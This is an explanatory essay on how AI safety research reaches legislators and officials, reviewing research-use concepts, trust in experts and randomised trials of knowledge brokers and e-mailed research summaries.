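# How AI safety research reaches government decision-makers: channels, trust and quality of contact

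## What it means for research to inform a government decision

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to measure or prevent it. Researchers do this work in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and AI companies. They mostly produce evaluations (tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without help), forecasts of how quickly such abilities will grow, analyses of incidents in which a system did something its developers hadn't intended, and proposals for rules. Few of the possible readers in government can check a finding themselves. These readers include legislators deciding whether to back a bill, advisers who write ministers' briefings, officials who draft regulations, and regulators who later have to judge whether companies have complied.

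The question of how research reaches government decision-makers is older than AI, and most of the measurement comes from health and social policy. Those results may not carry over perfectly to AI safety, because a health researcher can usually point to a disease or a programme, whereas an AI safety researcher is often talking about systems that nobody has built yet. But the concepts apply well enough, and it's hard to make sense of any particular case without them.

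### Why legislatures depend on outsiders

Legislatures don't have the staff to work most things out alone. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her December 2025 testimony to a US House subcommittee, Noveck put committee staff at roughly 40 percent below the 1980 level. In-house expertise at the three agencies that provide Congress with research, audits and cost estimates (the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office) has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 for each member. Noveck adds that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, which curtailed courts' deference to federal agencies, has pushed more of the detailed work of regulation back onto congressional offices.

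Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, was arguing for AI tools that sort public comments, so she had a reason to stress the overload. The percentage, measured against 1980, also doesn't show how many of the remaining staff know anything about AI. Still, the general problem isn't limited to the United States, and reading evidence takes staff time even when a government has asked for it. Noveck cites a UK Cabinet Office estimate that 25 analysts took three months to process one consultation with 30,000 responses.

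An office in that position tends to ask a person instead. For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 18 civil servants and 8 ministers or ministerial advisers in Australian state government, all connected with health policy, about how they choose researchers to consult. Nobody described a formal procedure. Over four fifths of the civil servants looked for new experts mainly through their networks, especially colleagues, while three quarters of the ministers and advisers relied on who was in the media.

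### Three kinds of use

"Using research" can mean several quite different things. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, set out the usual three. Instrumental use is when a study leads someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made. Conceptual use is when a study supplies new ideas or a new reading of the problem, and no decision changes. Symbolic use is when decision-makers cite research to legitimate a view they already hold. (Terms vary. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, call this last kind "tactical".)

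The case for taking conceptual use seriously owes most to Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor. In the 1960s the US government asked her to evaluate a War on Poverty programme; she delivered three volumes and heard nothing back. In 1977 she argued that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find solutions. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) then distinguished seven meanings of "use", partly so that social scientists would be less disappointed. Conaway, who has spent a career between research and education policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than the instrumental use that people assume is normal. For example, a former aide to the chairman of a US Senate committee says that research shaped how the aide's memos framed an issue but never determined a particular programme. The aide's account is on the website of the William T. Grant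 Foundation, which funds studies of how research gets used.

The three kinds overlap in practice. For *Increasing the use of evidence in health policy*, Campbell, Redman and colleagues (2009) interviewed 41 senior health researchers and 38 senior health officials in New South Wales. Among the researchers, 59 percent said their findings had made policymakers more aware of an issue, 49 percent said the findings had helped to choose the preferred option, and 49 percent said someone had used them to justify the final policy. These figures total 157 percent, so some researchers must have reported more than one use.

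Symbolic use may not always deserve its bad reputation. A minister who reached a sound position for sound reasons still has to persuade a sceptical cabinet, and a respected report helps. One politician interviewed by Haynes and colleagues was open about wanting researchers who were respected by their peers, for their "reflected competence". But symbolic use isn't evidence that the research changed anybody's mind.

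### Two communities

The best-known explanation for why so much research goes unused comes from Nathan Caplan, an American social psychologist. He argued in 1979 that researchers and officials belong to two communities with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers benefit from publishing new, carefully qualified work over a period of years, while officials need something they can use within days. As a result, officials see researchers as evasive, and researchers see officials as uninterested in the truth.

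A third of the policymakers whom Haynes and colleagues interviewed said that relationships with researchers had soured because the researcher had unrealistic expectations of government. One adviser had set up a group on a contentious social issue with a large research literature and had not thought to look for a researcher.

Reichmann and Wieser (2022), in *Open science at the science–policy interface*, reviewed 115 articles, many of them on health, and found that some version of the two-communities picture underlies most of this literature. They think the picture is misleading because it blames a lack of understanding between the two groups, which implies that clearer summaries, open access and more meetings would solve the problem. This leaves out most of what politicians do, such as worrying about re-election and striking compromises between competing groups. An official can understand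 a finding perfectly and still have good political reasons not to act on it. Reichmann and Wieser conclude that removing barriers to access won't by itself get research used.

The communities are also less separate than the theory implies. Of the officials in Campbell and colleagues' study, 68 percent had advised a research team in the past year, 47 percent had been active members of one, and 32 percent had written or co-written a research publication. The sample favoured officials with ties to research, since the institute that ran the study exists to link the two groups, but the results still show that the gap is not inevitable.

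### Six stages of uptake

A finding that influences a decision has to get through several stages on the way, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Access: the finding reaches someone in government. Journal charges are enough to stop it. Reichmann and Wieser report that some public servants use their university affiliations to get round the cost, which is no help to a colleague who has none.
2. Attention: someone actually considers it. Weiss's three volumes arrived, and as far as she could tell that was all that happened.
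3. Understanding: the reader grasps what the finding means for the question at hand. One politician told Haynes and colleagues that merely understanding what researchers are saying is "a big, big problem".
4. Public position: the decision-maker says something in public that reflects the finding. DARE, a drug education programme that American police officers taught in schools, is a likely failure here. As Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues, in *US state government and DARE*, describe it, evaluators consistently questioned whether it had any lasting effect on drug use, while the programme itself stayed widely popular.
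5. Text: the finding shapes the wording of a law or decision. A civil servant in the Australian interviews doubted that a single well-connected researcher could manage this for any large policy, because there are "so many gates along the way" where a proposal can drop out.
6. Implementation: practice changes. In New South Wales, 60 percent of the officials had used research to evaluate the implementation or impact of their policies on less than a quarter of occasions. A finding can get into a policy document and nobody checks what happened next.

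Landry and colleagues measured something close to this by asking 1,229 Canadian social scientists what had become of their research over the previous five years, using a six-level scale.

| Rung | Scholars who reached it | Scholars who stopped just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: the scholar passed results on to users | 868 | 361 |
| Cognition: users read and understood them | 800 | 68 |
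| Reference: users cited them | 630 | 170 |
| Effort: users tried to adopt them | 534 | 96 |
| Influence: they affected a choice or decision | 460 | 74 |
| Application: users applied or extended them | 412 | 48 |

The largest loss comes at the first step, where 29 percent of the scholars rarely or never passed their results on to anyone who might use them. The later steps seem surprisingly easy, since nearly half of those who got onto the ladder reached the top, but I would not rely on that finding.

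The scholars were assessing their own work, an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, and the users were "practitioners and professionals", who are mostly easier to reach than a legislature. The ladder also assumes that each rung depends on the one below, but a legislator can take a public position on a report she has never opened.

### Amount and quality of contact

The amount of contact is the number of meetings, messages or exchange partners, and how often contact recurs. The quality of contact is how far it is trusted, two-way, attentive to the other side's concerns and relevant to a decision someone has to make. A mass briefing creates a lot of contact, possibly of very low quality, while a single phone call from an official who is stuck on a clause may be of very high quality.

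Campbell and colleagues found that forums were the most common form of contact among the 38 officials, but the least valued. Thirty-three officials had attended forums to hear about research findings, and only 12 rated this as useful. Fewer (28) regularly used a researcher as a sounding board for policy work, but 20 of them found it useful. Eighteen had researchers as active members of a policy committee, and 14 found this useful.

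The amount and quality of contact are hard to separate in practice, because people usually come to trust each other by meeting repeatedly, and officials go back to the people they trust. A count of meetings therefore partly reflects both. Landry and colleagues found that links with users helped scholars reach the first two rungs of their ladder of research use, but no higher. Theirs is only one of several attempts to test this.

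### What trust consists of

*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* defines trust as dependence on someone combined with vulnerability to risk. An official who relies on a researcher takes the risk that the researcher may be wrong, leak a private conversation, or publicly denounce a policy after helping to write it.

Haynes and colleagues group the qualities their interviewees looked for into competence, integrity and benevolence. Competence includes an academic record, but also knowing how government works and giving advice that someone can act on. Integrity means reporting research faithfully, having sincere motives and being independent. Benevolence here means commitment to the policy the official is trying to bring about.

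Independence needs to be monitored separately from benevolence because the two can conflict. Once they had settled on a direction, the same officials who wanted "frank and fearless advice" seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side". Politicians also valued independence because it looks good to the public. Six of the eight politicians mentioned public perception of it, compared with four of the 18 civil servants.

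Competence may be the easiest part of trust for scientists to establish. *'Follow the science'*, a 2024 article on public trust during the coronavirus pandemic, notes that people generally rate scientists' competence above their benevolence or integrity, though this may not hold for civil servants. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* argues that even trust in someone's expertise has a moral side, since it depends on the expert admitting uncertainty and handling conflicts of interest properly. This matters for AI because some of the people who know most about a model work for the company that a law would regulate, so one can question their independence without doubting their competence.

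Empathy here means understanding what the other person has to decide, by when, who will attack her for it and what she can't say in public. It's easy to confuse with liking and agreement, but the Australian interviews help to separate them. All the politicians and two thirds of the civil servants preferred researchers with a solid understanding of government, which is close to empathy in this sense. Liking mattered less. Nearly a quarter of the civil servants had worked with researchers they considered poor collaborators and would do so again if they expected a good result. No one suggested that critics of government necessarily made poor collaborators. Agreement mattered most once the officials had chosen a policy, and at that point a researcher who understood them perfectly but disagreed could still be turned away.

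### Four roles for an expert

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles an expert can take in a decision, using the example of a visitor to a town who wants somewhere to eat. The pure scientist offers general facts about nutrition and no further help. The science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, as a hotel concierge would. The issue advocate argues for one restaurant. The honest broker sets out all the restaurants, with enough information for the visitor to choose according to her own tastes.

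In AI policy, a pure scientist would publish a test of a model's hacking ability and stop there. A science arbiter would explain to a committee what the test did and didn't measure. An issue advocate would ask the committee to pass a specific bill. An honest broker, which in practice is more often a panel than a person, would lay out mandatory testing, liability rules, voluntary commitments and doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each. (An honest broker is not the same as a knowledge broker, who connects researchers with decision-makers and may or may not lay out every option.)

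Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate, but he objects to advocates who present themselves as scientists or arbiters, which makes a preference about outcomes look like a finding. The temptation to do this is strong with AI, because how much risk is too much is a value judgement that evidence alone can't settle. The roles also suit different stages of a decision. Haynes and colleagues' interviewees wanted breadth and big ideas when setting an agenda, and people who could win over stakeholders when building consensus. An honest broker who arrives during consensus-building may find that nobody wants the full list of options any more.

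### Why influence is hard to attribute

Suppose a minister reads a report on AI and cyberattacks in March and announces a bill in June. By then she has probably heard much the same from a newspaper, a foreign counterpart, two campaign groups and her own officials. Any of these sources could claim credit for the bill, and all of them may be partly right. Credit is even harder to assign in cases of conceptual use, because an idea that has slowly changed how a department thinks is no longer linked to its source.

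Officials also choose whom they listen to. Haynes and colleagues point out that experts recommended by an official's colleague are more likely to share that colleague's perspective. So if a researcher had many meetings with officials before a law that matches her advice, they may have met with her because the law was already planned.

There are also few written records of how research informs decisions. Reichmann and Wieser note that much of the contact is informal, so outsiders can't see it, and that policymakers tend to treat scientific input as an internal matter, which keeps even committees' recommendations out of public view. Haynes and colleagues spoke to politicians directly and still could not work out how those politicians had first come across the best-known experts.

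The remaining method is to ask people, and their answers vary widely. Two thirds of the researchers in Campbell and colleagues' study said their findings had informed health policy or practice in New South Wales. In an earlier Australian study they cite, only 9 percent of lead investigators on completed medical research grants believed their work had had any impact on health policy. The samples and questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, so it is hard to rely on either number.

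Randomly choosing which offices to contact helps separate the effect of contact from other influences. Staff in both groups read the same newspapers, and both groups include people who were already convinced, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the contact. A trial that runs for a few months will still miss the effect of an idea that takes ten years to influence decisions.

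## Randomised trials of brokers between researchers and lawmakers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration is a Pennsylvania State University programme whose employees act as knowledge brokers, introducing researchers to members of the US Congress and their staff. In 2019 Crowley and colleagues tested the programme on 96 offices of the 116th Congress that had agreed to take part, choosing at random which ones got the brokers. The trial dealt with child and family policy, and the researchers knew of no earlier experiment like it on Congress.

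A pilot two Congresses earlier had already given some sign that offices wanted the help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the brokers matched researchers with ten offices and received 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis.

### How the brokers work

The programme has seven steps and begins with legislative offices. A broker e-mails staff to ask for a meeting, then interviews them about what their member wants to achieve in the current session. If several offices mention the opioid crisis, for example, the brokers look for researchers who study substance use and are willing to help. They also keep a catalogue of researchers' expertise.

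Next they train the researchers in how congressional offices work, how to explain research to them, and the legal difference between informing and lobbying. Researchers also practise responding to the interests that staff raised in the first interviews. They may offer evidence on a bill but may not press anyone to support it, which makes their role close to that of Pielke's science arbiter.

A second interview covers what the office needs in the short term. The broker then invites a few researchers to meet the staff, choosing them by their interests, their availability and whether they have taken part before, and preferably picking people who have worked in the member's home state. The researchers and staff are supposed to work out together what the research means for the office's problem. Straight after the meeting, they agree on goals, a timeline and a contact person. In the seventh step,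 which is open-ended, researchers respond to the office's requests, perhaps by summarising a literature, speaking at a briefing, preparing testimony or reviewing the wording of a draft bill.

In principle, this is high-quality contact because it is two-way and starts from a decision that someone has to make. Some offices met the brokers several times and others less often, depending on how clear the next steps were.

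### What changed in Congress

The control offices got research-based materials that were already public. Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the full programme or a conventional training course in policy engagement.

Staff, most often legislative assistants, rated statements about the value of research on a five-point scale in early 2019 and again about six months later. Coders went through every bill the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began in April 2019, picked out those on children and families, and marked the ones that referred to research.

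| Outcome | Full programme compared with control | Stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff value research for understanding issues (conceptual use) | 7% higher (p = 0.04) | Attention, at most |
| Staff value research for developing policy (instrumental use) | No detectable difference (p = 0.77) | Attention, at most |
| Staff value research for justifying or opposing proposals (symbolic use) | No detectable difference (p = 0.36) | Attention, at most |
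| Offices introducing a child and family bill with research language | 23.3% more | Text, but of a bill and not a law |
| Offices introducing a child and family bill without research language | 20.8% fewer | Text, but of a bill and not a law |
| Researchers' engagement with policymakers | Steady, while it fell in the control group | Access |
| Researchers' knowledge of lobbying rules | Rose, while it fell in the control group | Preparation for access |

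The survey effect is small. If the control offices averaged about 4 out of 5, a gap of 7 percent is less than a third of a point. The p value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The survey also measures an attitude, and a staffer can believe that research helps her understand issues without having taken in any particular finding.

The result on bills is more interesting but less clear. The offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation in those six months. Of these, 405 dealt with children and families, and 108 of those contained research language. The article's percentages imply that 60 of 92 offices introduced at least one such bill, so four of the original 96 seem to be missing from this count. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, and they hadn't differed in the six months before the trial.

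"23.30% more" offices could be a ratio or a difference in percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the first reading means roughly six more offices in the brokered group and the second means roughly eleven more. A gap of six could easily be due to chance, whereas a gap of eleven probably isn't. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, call the difference statistically significant, which favours eleven, but the main text of the trial report has no confidence interval that would settle it. A team member's article on Social Science Space, *connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), reports the result as 23 percent more bills, which is a different quantity because a single office can introduce ten bills.

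The abstract also overstates the effect on researchers, describing them as having advanced their policy engagement. Their engagement held steady, and the difference between the groups arose because the control group's engagement fell significantly. Crowley and colleagues link the fall to the political climate, as many of the researchers were very worried about how the federal government was using science at the time. Preventing such a decline is a real benefit, but a more modest one than increasing engagement.

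### Reasons for caution

Research language in a bill is only a proxy for lawmakers' use of research. The coders counted references to evidence, statistical results and peer-reviewed work, but they also counted calls for new studies. A bill that orders an agency to commission a study would count even if no existing finding had influenced it. The programme also lets offices ask researchers to review or supply legislative language, so researchers may have written some of the phrases that the coders counted.

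Staff may also have had tactical reasons to add such phrases. Crowley and Scott report that federal behavioural health bills that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. This correlation may not be causal, since bills with more staff work behind them probably cite more research and do better for other reasons. But a staffer who has noticed the pattern could easily add a citation to a finished draft, which would be a symbolic use of research.

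The survey doesn't help rule this out. Staff in the brokered offices valued instrumental use no more than control staff did, although instrumental use is what the bill measure is supposed to pick up. Crowley and colleagues suggest that building trust led to open, exploratory conversations and less focus on specific policy questions. That may be right, but it's odd given that the programme's brokers begin by asking offices for their specific questions.

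The trial also has more common weaknesses. The staff knew whether brokers had been helping them, and people who have just spent months with helpful researchers are likely to speak well of research. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence* (Long, Green and colleagues, 2020) describes the congressional survey as newly developed and the validation of such tools as still emerging. The team that built the programme also ran the trial. Six months is long enough to see bills introduced but not to see many of them become law, let alone be implemented. The participating members resembled Congress as a whole in age, sex and race, but their offices had all accepted an offer of help with child and family policy, so the results may not apply to offices that would have ignored it.

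The trial also can't isolate the effect of trust. The brokered offices got interviews, researchers chosen to fit their needs, meetings and follow-up, while the control offices got documents. Any one of these differences might have produced the result. Sending each office the right paper at the right time might have worked as well as the meetings, but the trial didn't test this.

Child policy was also a friendly field. Scott says in *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) that issues relating to children are important to everyone across the political spectrum. People still disagree about child policy, but a bill on AI safety usually imposes costs on particular companies, which can send their own experts to the same lawmakers' offices.

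### E-mailing state legislators

Brokers are expensive, because somebody has to hold all those meetings. During the pandemic the same group tried something cheaper, which they call the SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE). Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, took 4,050 US state legislators who sat on health committees and randomly assigned three quarters of them to receive research by e-mail. (An even split would have been the usual choice, but they thought it unethical to withhold information from more legislators than the statistics required.)

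Over 13 months these legislators and their staff received up to 75 e-mails. Each linked to a research summary, usually one or two pages long, and was sent in the name of the researcher who wrote the summary, with an offer to answer questions. The team drew on what legislative staff had been asking the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's brokers when choosing topics. The control group got no e-mails. The outcome was the number of social media posts about COVID-19 in which a legislator used any of about 200 research phrases, such as "data shows" or "evidence-based".

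Legislators on the mailing list produced 24 percent more of these posts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 48 percent. The absolute effect is tiny, an estimated 789 extra posts among roughly 3,000 legislators over 16 months, or about one for every four legislators. About 70 percent of the whole sample never wrote such a post, and the e-mails had no detectable effect on whether a legislator wrote any.

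This outcome only just belongs to the public position stage, because Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts described research accurately. A legislator who wrote that the data shows masks are useless would have counted as a success. The e-mails also unintentionally reduced posts about producing or sharing new research by 69 percent relative to the control group. (The abstract gives 31 percent, apparently a misreading of the rate ratio of 0.31.) Scott and colleagues speculate that legislators with a steady supply of research saw less need for more.

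The SCOPE researchers stress its relational side, but their figures suggest that relationships can't explain much of the effect. Each mailing led to an average of about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Seventy-five mailings would have led to about 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators, so the great majority of recipients never spoke to a researcher. If the effect is real, most of it probably came from people reading, or at least skimming, the mailings.

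Small details affect whether anyone opens such an e-mail. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) summarises four quick trials of e-mailed fact sheets. The tactics that most often raised engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee. How common the problem was in the legislator's state mostly made no difference. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks, so an AI safety organisation that copied these e-mails exactly might still get a worse response.

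### Which staffers agree to meet

Brokers who can't meet everybody have to decide where to spend their time. O'Neill, Pugel and colleagues (2024), in *Which staffers are worth forming relationships with to further science?*, examined which staffers agreed to a first meeting and which went on to a sustained relationship. Their sample was 749 federal staffers whom the Research-to-Policy Collaboration had contacted between September 2021 and August 2022.

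Mid-level staff, such as legislative aides, were three and a half times as likely as junior staff, such as interns, to agree to a first meeting. Democratic staffers were one and a half times as likely to agree as Republican ones. The longer a lawmaker had been in office, the less likely their staff were to keep meeting the brokers.

O'Neill and colleagues advise brokers to concentrate on mid-level staff in offices with shorter tenures. This is sensible for getting meetings, since the outcome measured here is willingness to meet, but the offices most willing to meet may not have the most influence over a bill. Long-serving members tend to hold the senior committee posts, and their staff have had years to find their own experts. A broker who follows the advice too closely could build many good relationships in offices with very little influence over legislation.

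The party difference is similarly hard to explain. It might reflect the subject, the brokers' university affiliation, or a general difference in how the two parties' staff treat outside researchers, and the figures can't separate these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues expect that brokers will need to work harder to establish credibility with Republican staff, perhaps in person or through mutual acquaintances, and still want them to keep a balance between the parties. A broker who took only the easiest meetings would end up meeting mostly with one party, and the other would have good reason to stop seeing her as neutral.

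### A Canadian trial in which the broker added nothing overall

In *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) tested a broker against well-chosen information without one, a comparison the congressional trial lacks. They invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. The trial looked at decisions about which programmes to run to promote healthy body weight in children.

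Dobbins and colleagues assigned 36 departments to each of three groups. The first had access to an online registry of research reviews. The second also received seven weekly e-mails, each linking to a review that matched the recipient's responsibilities. The third had the registry, the e-mails and a knowledge broker, who got in touch at least once a month, offered a site visit of a day or two, ran workshops, and helped staff fit the evidence into local plans. They expected the group with a broker to do best.

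The three groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, which was how far staff said research had figured in a recent programme decision. The second outcome was how many of 11 evidence-backed policies and programmes each department was running. The e-mail group gained 1.67 more of these than the registry group (95 percent interval 0.37 to 2.97). The estimate for the broker group was −0.19 (−1.50 to 1.12), even though those departments had received the same e-mails.

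The e-mail group had started about one policy behind, however, so part of its gain may just be catching up. By the end it led by less than one policy, running about 6.9 of the 11, compared with 6.2 in the registry group and 6.1 in the broker group. Still, of the five randomised trials in the systematic review *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* that measured changes in practice, only this one found a significant difference between groups.

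The results also varied with how much a department already valued research. In departments that placed relatively little value on it, the broker group improved most. In departments that already valued it highly, the e-mail group improved a great deal and the broker group, if anything, got worse. Perhaps people who are already looking for evidence mainly lack the time to find it, and a broker's training sessions take up more of that time. Dobbins and colleagues also wonder whether the programme's complexity diluted the message.

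Brokers may still work despite this result. About 30 percent of the departments assigned a broker had little or nothing to do with her. In 30 percent of departments, different people answered the first and second surveys. One full-time broker covered 30 departments, and a year may be too short to build trust with that many. *Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health* (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015) describes later work by the same team in which brokers supported three departments much more intensively, by training front-line staff, guiding specialists one to one and advising management on procedures.

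### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested a much shorter intervention in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities at its late 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor spent half an hour presenting trials which had found that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, then took questions for 15 minutes, and the mayors left with a printed brief. About 38 percent of those invited attended.

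Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32 percent. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 21 points and the result is borderline statistically significant. Averaged over all the invited mayors, most of whom didn't attend, the effect was about 4 points.

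If the estimate holds, one session was enough to get a finding implemented, a stage the congressional trial couldn't track. The mayors' tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters than officials elsewhere, so the information seems to have spread within the town halls. It's less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues accept that some may only have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well.

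A companion experiment gives some reason to think that officials take evidence into account. The researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The average shift was greater for large studies than for small ones.

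### When information is enough

The Brazilian trial shows that a large amount of contact isn't always necessary, though relationships may still have mattered. The confederation that hosted the session trains mayors, has thousands of municipal governments as members and argues for their interests in the capital, so the researchers benefited from trust it had built over years. Hjort and colleagues say that mayors might respond differently to the same findings from a think tank or the media.

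The policy was also very easy to adopt. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and the letters were cheap and not obviously controversial. Several trials had measured their effect, and a mayor could introduce them largely on her own authority. The Canadian e-mails worked best under similar conditions, when managers already valued research and the reviews matched a choice they had to make. In both cases, the recipients knew what they wanted and mainly needed to find out what worked.

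AI safety research seldom shows which policy works. If an evaluation finds that a model can break into computer networks, a legislator still has to decide whether this calls for mandatory testing, liability rules, security requirements or nothing. She won't have a set of trials showing which of these reduces harm, and she'll need other people's votes for whichever she picks. Talking to someone who understands both the finding and her position could help her a lot at that point. The gains in Canadian departments that placed less value on research fit this view, but they are weak evidence because they come from a subgroup of one trial. Once an office has settled on a question, such as how other countries define a serious AI incident, a two-page answer from a credible source may work as well as a meeting.

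None of these experiments dealt with AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff have run an e-mail experiment on AI policy with US state legislators, but its design is closer to SCOPE than to a trial of brokers. The topics of the other trials also had little organised opposition, except for COVID-19, where the researchers measured only the language of posts. MacKillop, Quarmby and Downe (2020) complain in *Does knowledge brokering facilitate evidence-based policy?* that research on brokers pays too little attention to politics. This gap is serious for AI because a company lobbyist can do most of what a good broker does, such as knowing the staff, asking what they need, answering quickly and bringing an expert along.

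## Studies comparing trust and personal ties with the amount of contact

Most officials already have people they turn to before any broker arrives, so another way to study contact is to map these existing ties and check whether better-connected people use more research. Shearer, Dion and Lavis (2014) did this in *Exchanging and using research evidence in health policy networks* for three health policies in Burkina Faso: treating sick children in their communities, treating malaria at home, and removing patients' fees for HIV drugs.

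### Counting exchanges in Burkina Faso

Shearer and colleagues began with two central people for each policy and asked whom they had dealt with while formulating it. They put the same question to everyone named, and so on for four rounds, which gave them 101 names. They interviewed 69 of these people, who worked for government, charities, foreign donors and research organisations. Each interviewee said which people on their own list they had given research evidence to and which they had asked for it. An exchange counted as a tie if either person reported it.

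A person's degree is the number of ties they have. Out-degree is the number they send, and in-degree is the number they receive. For example, in a network of evidence sharing, an official who has passed a malaria study to three colleagues and received one from a donor has an out-degree of three and an in-degree of one. Requests for evidence form a separate network, with its own in-degrees and out-degrees.

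Each person's use of research was also scored from the interviews. People counted as users if they had cited research in their own reports, documents or conversations, or had tried to use it in a decision. Attending a meeting about the research wasn't enough. Between about a third and just over two fifths of people counted as users, depending on the policy.

In all three networks, people who gave research to others were more likely to use it themselves. Shearer and colleagues conclude that each additional exchange makes a person more likely to use research, and that how connected a person is predicts use better than their rank, employer or research experience.

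### How much weight the HIV estimate can bear

For the HIV policy, the estimate for actively providing evidence is a log odds of 3.31 (standard error 1.34). Raising e to the power 3.31 gives an odds ratio of about 27, meaning that the odds of being a user (users divided by non-users) were about 27 times as high among people who provided evidence. The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.68 to 5.94, which converts to odds ratios from about 2 to about 380. The effect could therefore be anywhere from moderate to large enough to make research use almost automatic.

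The interval is so wide because the estimate comes from only 19 people, six of whom were users. Readers can work out the counts, since only one way of dividing the six users and 13 non-users produces both 3.31 and 1.34.

| HIV policy | Used research | Did not use research |
|---|---|---|
| Active providers of evidence | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 11 |

Seventy-one percent of the active providers used research, compared with 8 percent of the others. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But if just one of the five active providers who used research had not given out any evidence, the odds ratio would fall from 27 to 11, and if two had not, the confidence interval would include no effect. A sample this small can suggest that a relationship exists, but it gives almost no information about how strong the relationship is.

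The same arithmetic works for every other estimate of this kind in the article. Shearer and colleagues describe degree as a continuous count, but their figures match what one would get by sorting people into two groups, probably those who had exchanged any evidence and those who had not. If so, the results can't support the claim about additional exchanges, because they don't show whether a fourth exchange adds anything to the third.

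The comparison with personal attributes is also hard to check. Shearer and colleagues say they based it on models that combined degree with attributes, but the article reports results only for degree on its own. Even with those results, six users would be too few to separate the effects of several factors.

A more basic problem is that the measure of research use overlaps with the measure of giving research to colleagues. Someone who cites research in conversation counts as a user, and giving a colleague a study usually involves talking about it, so some association between the two is almost guaranteed. Receiving research, which researchers hope will influence officials, had no detectable association with use in any of the three networks, and the estimate was slightly negative in two of them.

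Interest in evidence may also lead to personal ties, instead of resulting from them. A person who already likes to work from evidence will tend to share studies and ask for more. Decision-makers also form ties deliberately when they want evidence. R4D, a non-profit that works on health systems in poorer countries, describes how President Mahama of Ghana hand-picked a well-known health economist, Chris Atim, to lead an independent review committee. Anyone who mapped that network later would find Atim well connected to the president, but the president's interest in a review came first.

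Finally, degree doesn't measure trust, and it only partly measures the amount of contact, because it counts partners and not how often they talk. An official who e-mails an unread report to four people has a higher out-degree (four) than one who telephones a single trusted adviser every week (one).

### More exchange but less influence

Comparing the three policies is more informative about quality, although three is a small number of cases. The child health network had the most exchange of evidence for its size and the highest share of users. Yet Shearer and colleagues report from linked research that evidence there mostly served to justify positions that certain actors had already taken. Development partners (foreign donors and aid organisations) were circulating studies to persuade hesitant officials. The HIV network had the fewest exchanges of evidence and the lowest share of users, but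 research did change that policy.

So the amount of exchange can rise because somebody is campaigning, and the counts of ties support this reading. Across the three policies, people met 44 of 52 requests for evidence, but 57 of the 101 ties in which someone provided evidence had no matching request. In child health, 21 of 37 had none. A busy network may therefore reflect what the senders want more than what the officials need. Unrequested research isn't necessarily bad, though. Warnings about new risks will nearly always be unrequested, since officials can't ask about a danger they haven't heard of.

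### Contact and use in 131 policy documents

Asking about one document at a time avoids some of these problems. Williamson, Makkar and Redman (2019), in *How was research engaged with and used*, studied 131 documents from six health agencies in Sydney, including guidelines, programme plans and internal strategies. For each document, they interviewed the person who had done most to produce it, usually within six months of its approval. They scored each interview from 0 to 9 on ten scales. Six scales covered engagement with research, such as searching for it, judging its quality and talking to researchers. The other four covered instrumental, conceptual, tactical (or symbolic) and imposed use, where imposed use is required by a rule or a funder.

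Measuring engagement separately from use improves on the Burkina Faso study, which mixes the two. Tactical use scored highest, averaging 6.9, compared with 5.8 for instrumental use and 5.6 for conceptual use. Williamson and colleagues don't see this as a bad sign, because staff increasingly had to show managers and committees that evidence supported a proposal.

Interviewees could name up to three barriers to using research and up to three things that had helped. They cited lack of time for 43 documents, poor access to journals for 34 and a lack of relevant research for 30. Neither the type nor the number of barriers predicted how much research the agency had engaged with or used. The agency that reported the fewest barriers also used the least research. Its staff often assumed that no relevant studies existed, or had to follow legislation that left little to decide, so they rarely got as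 far as trying to access a study.

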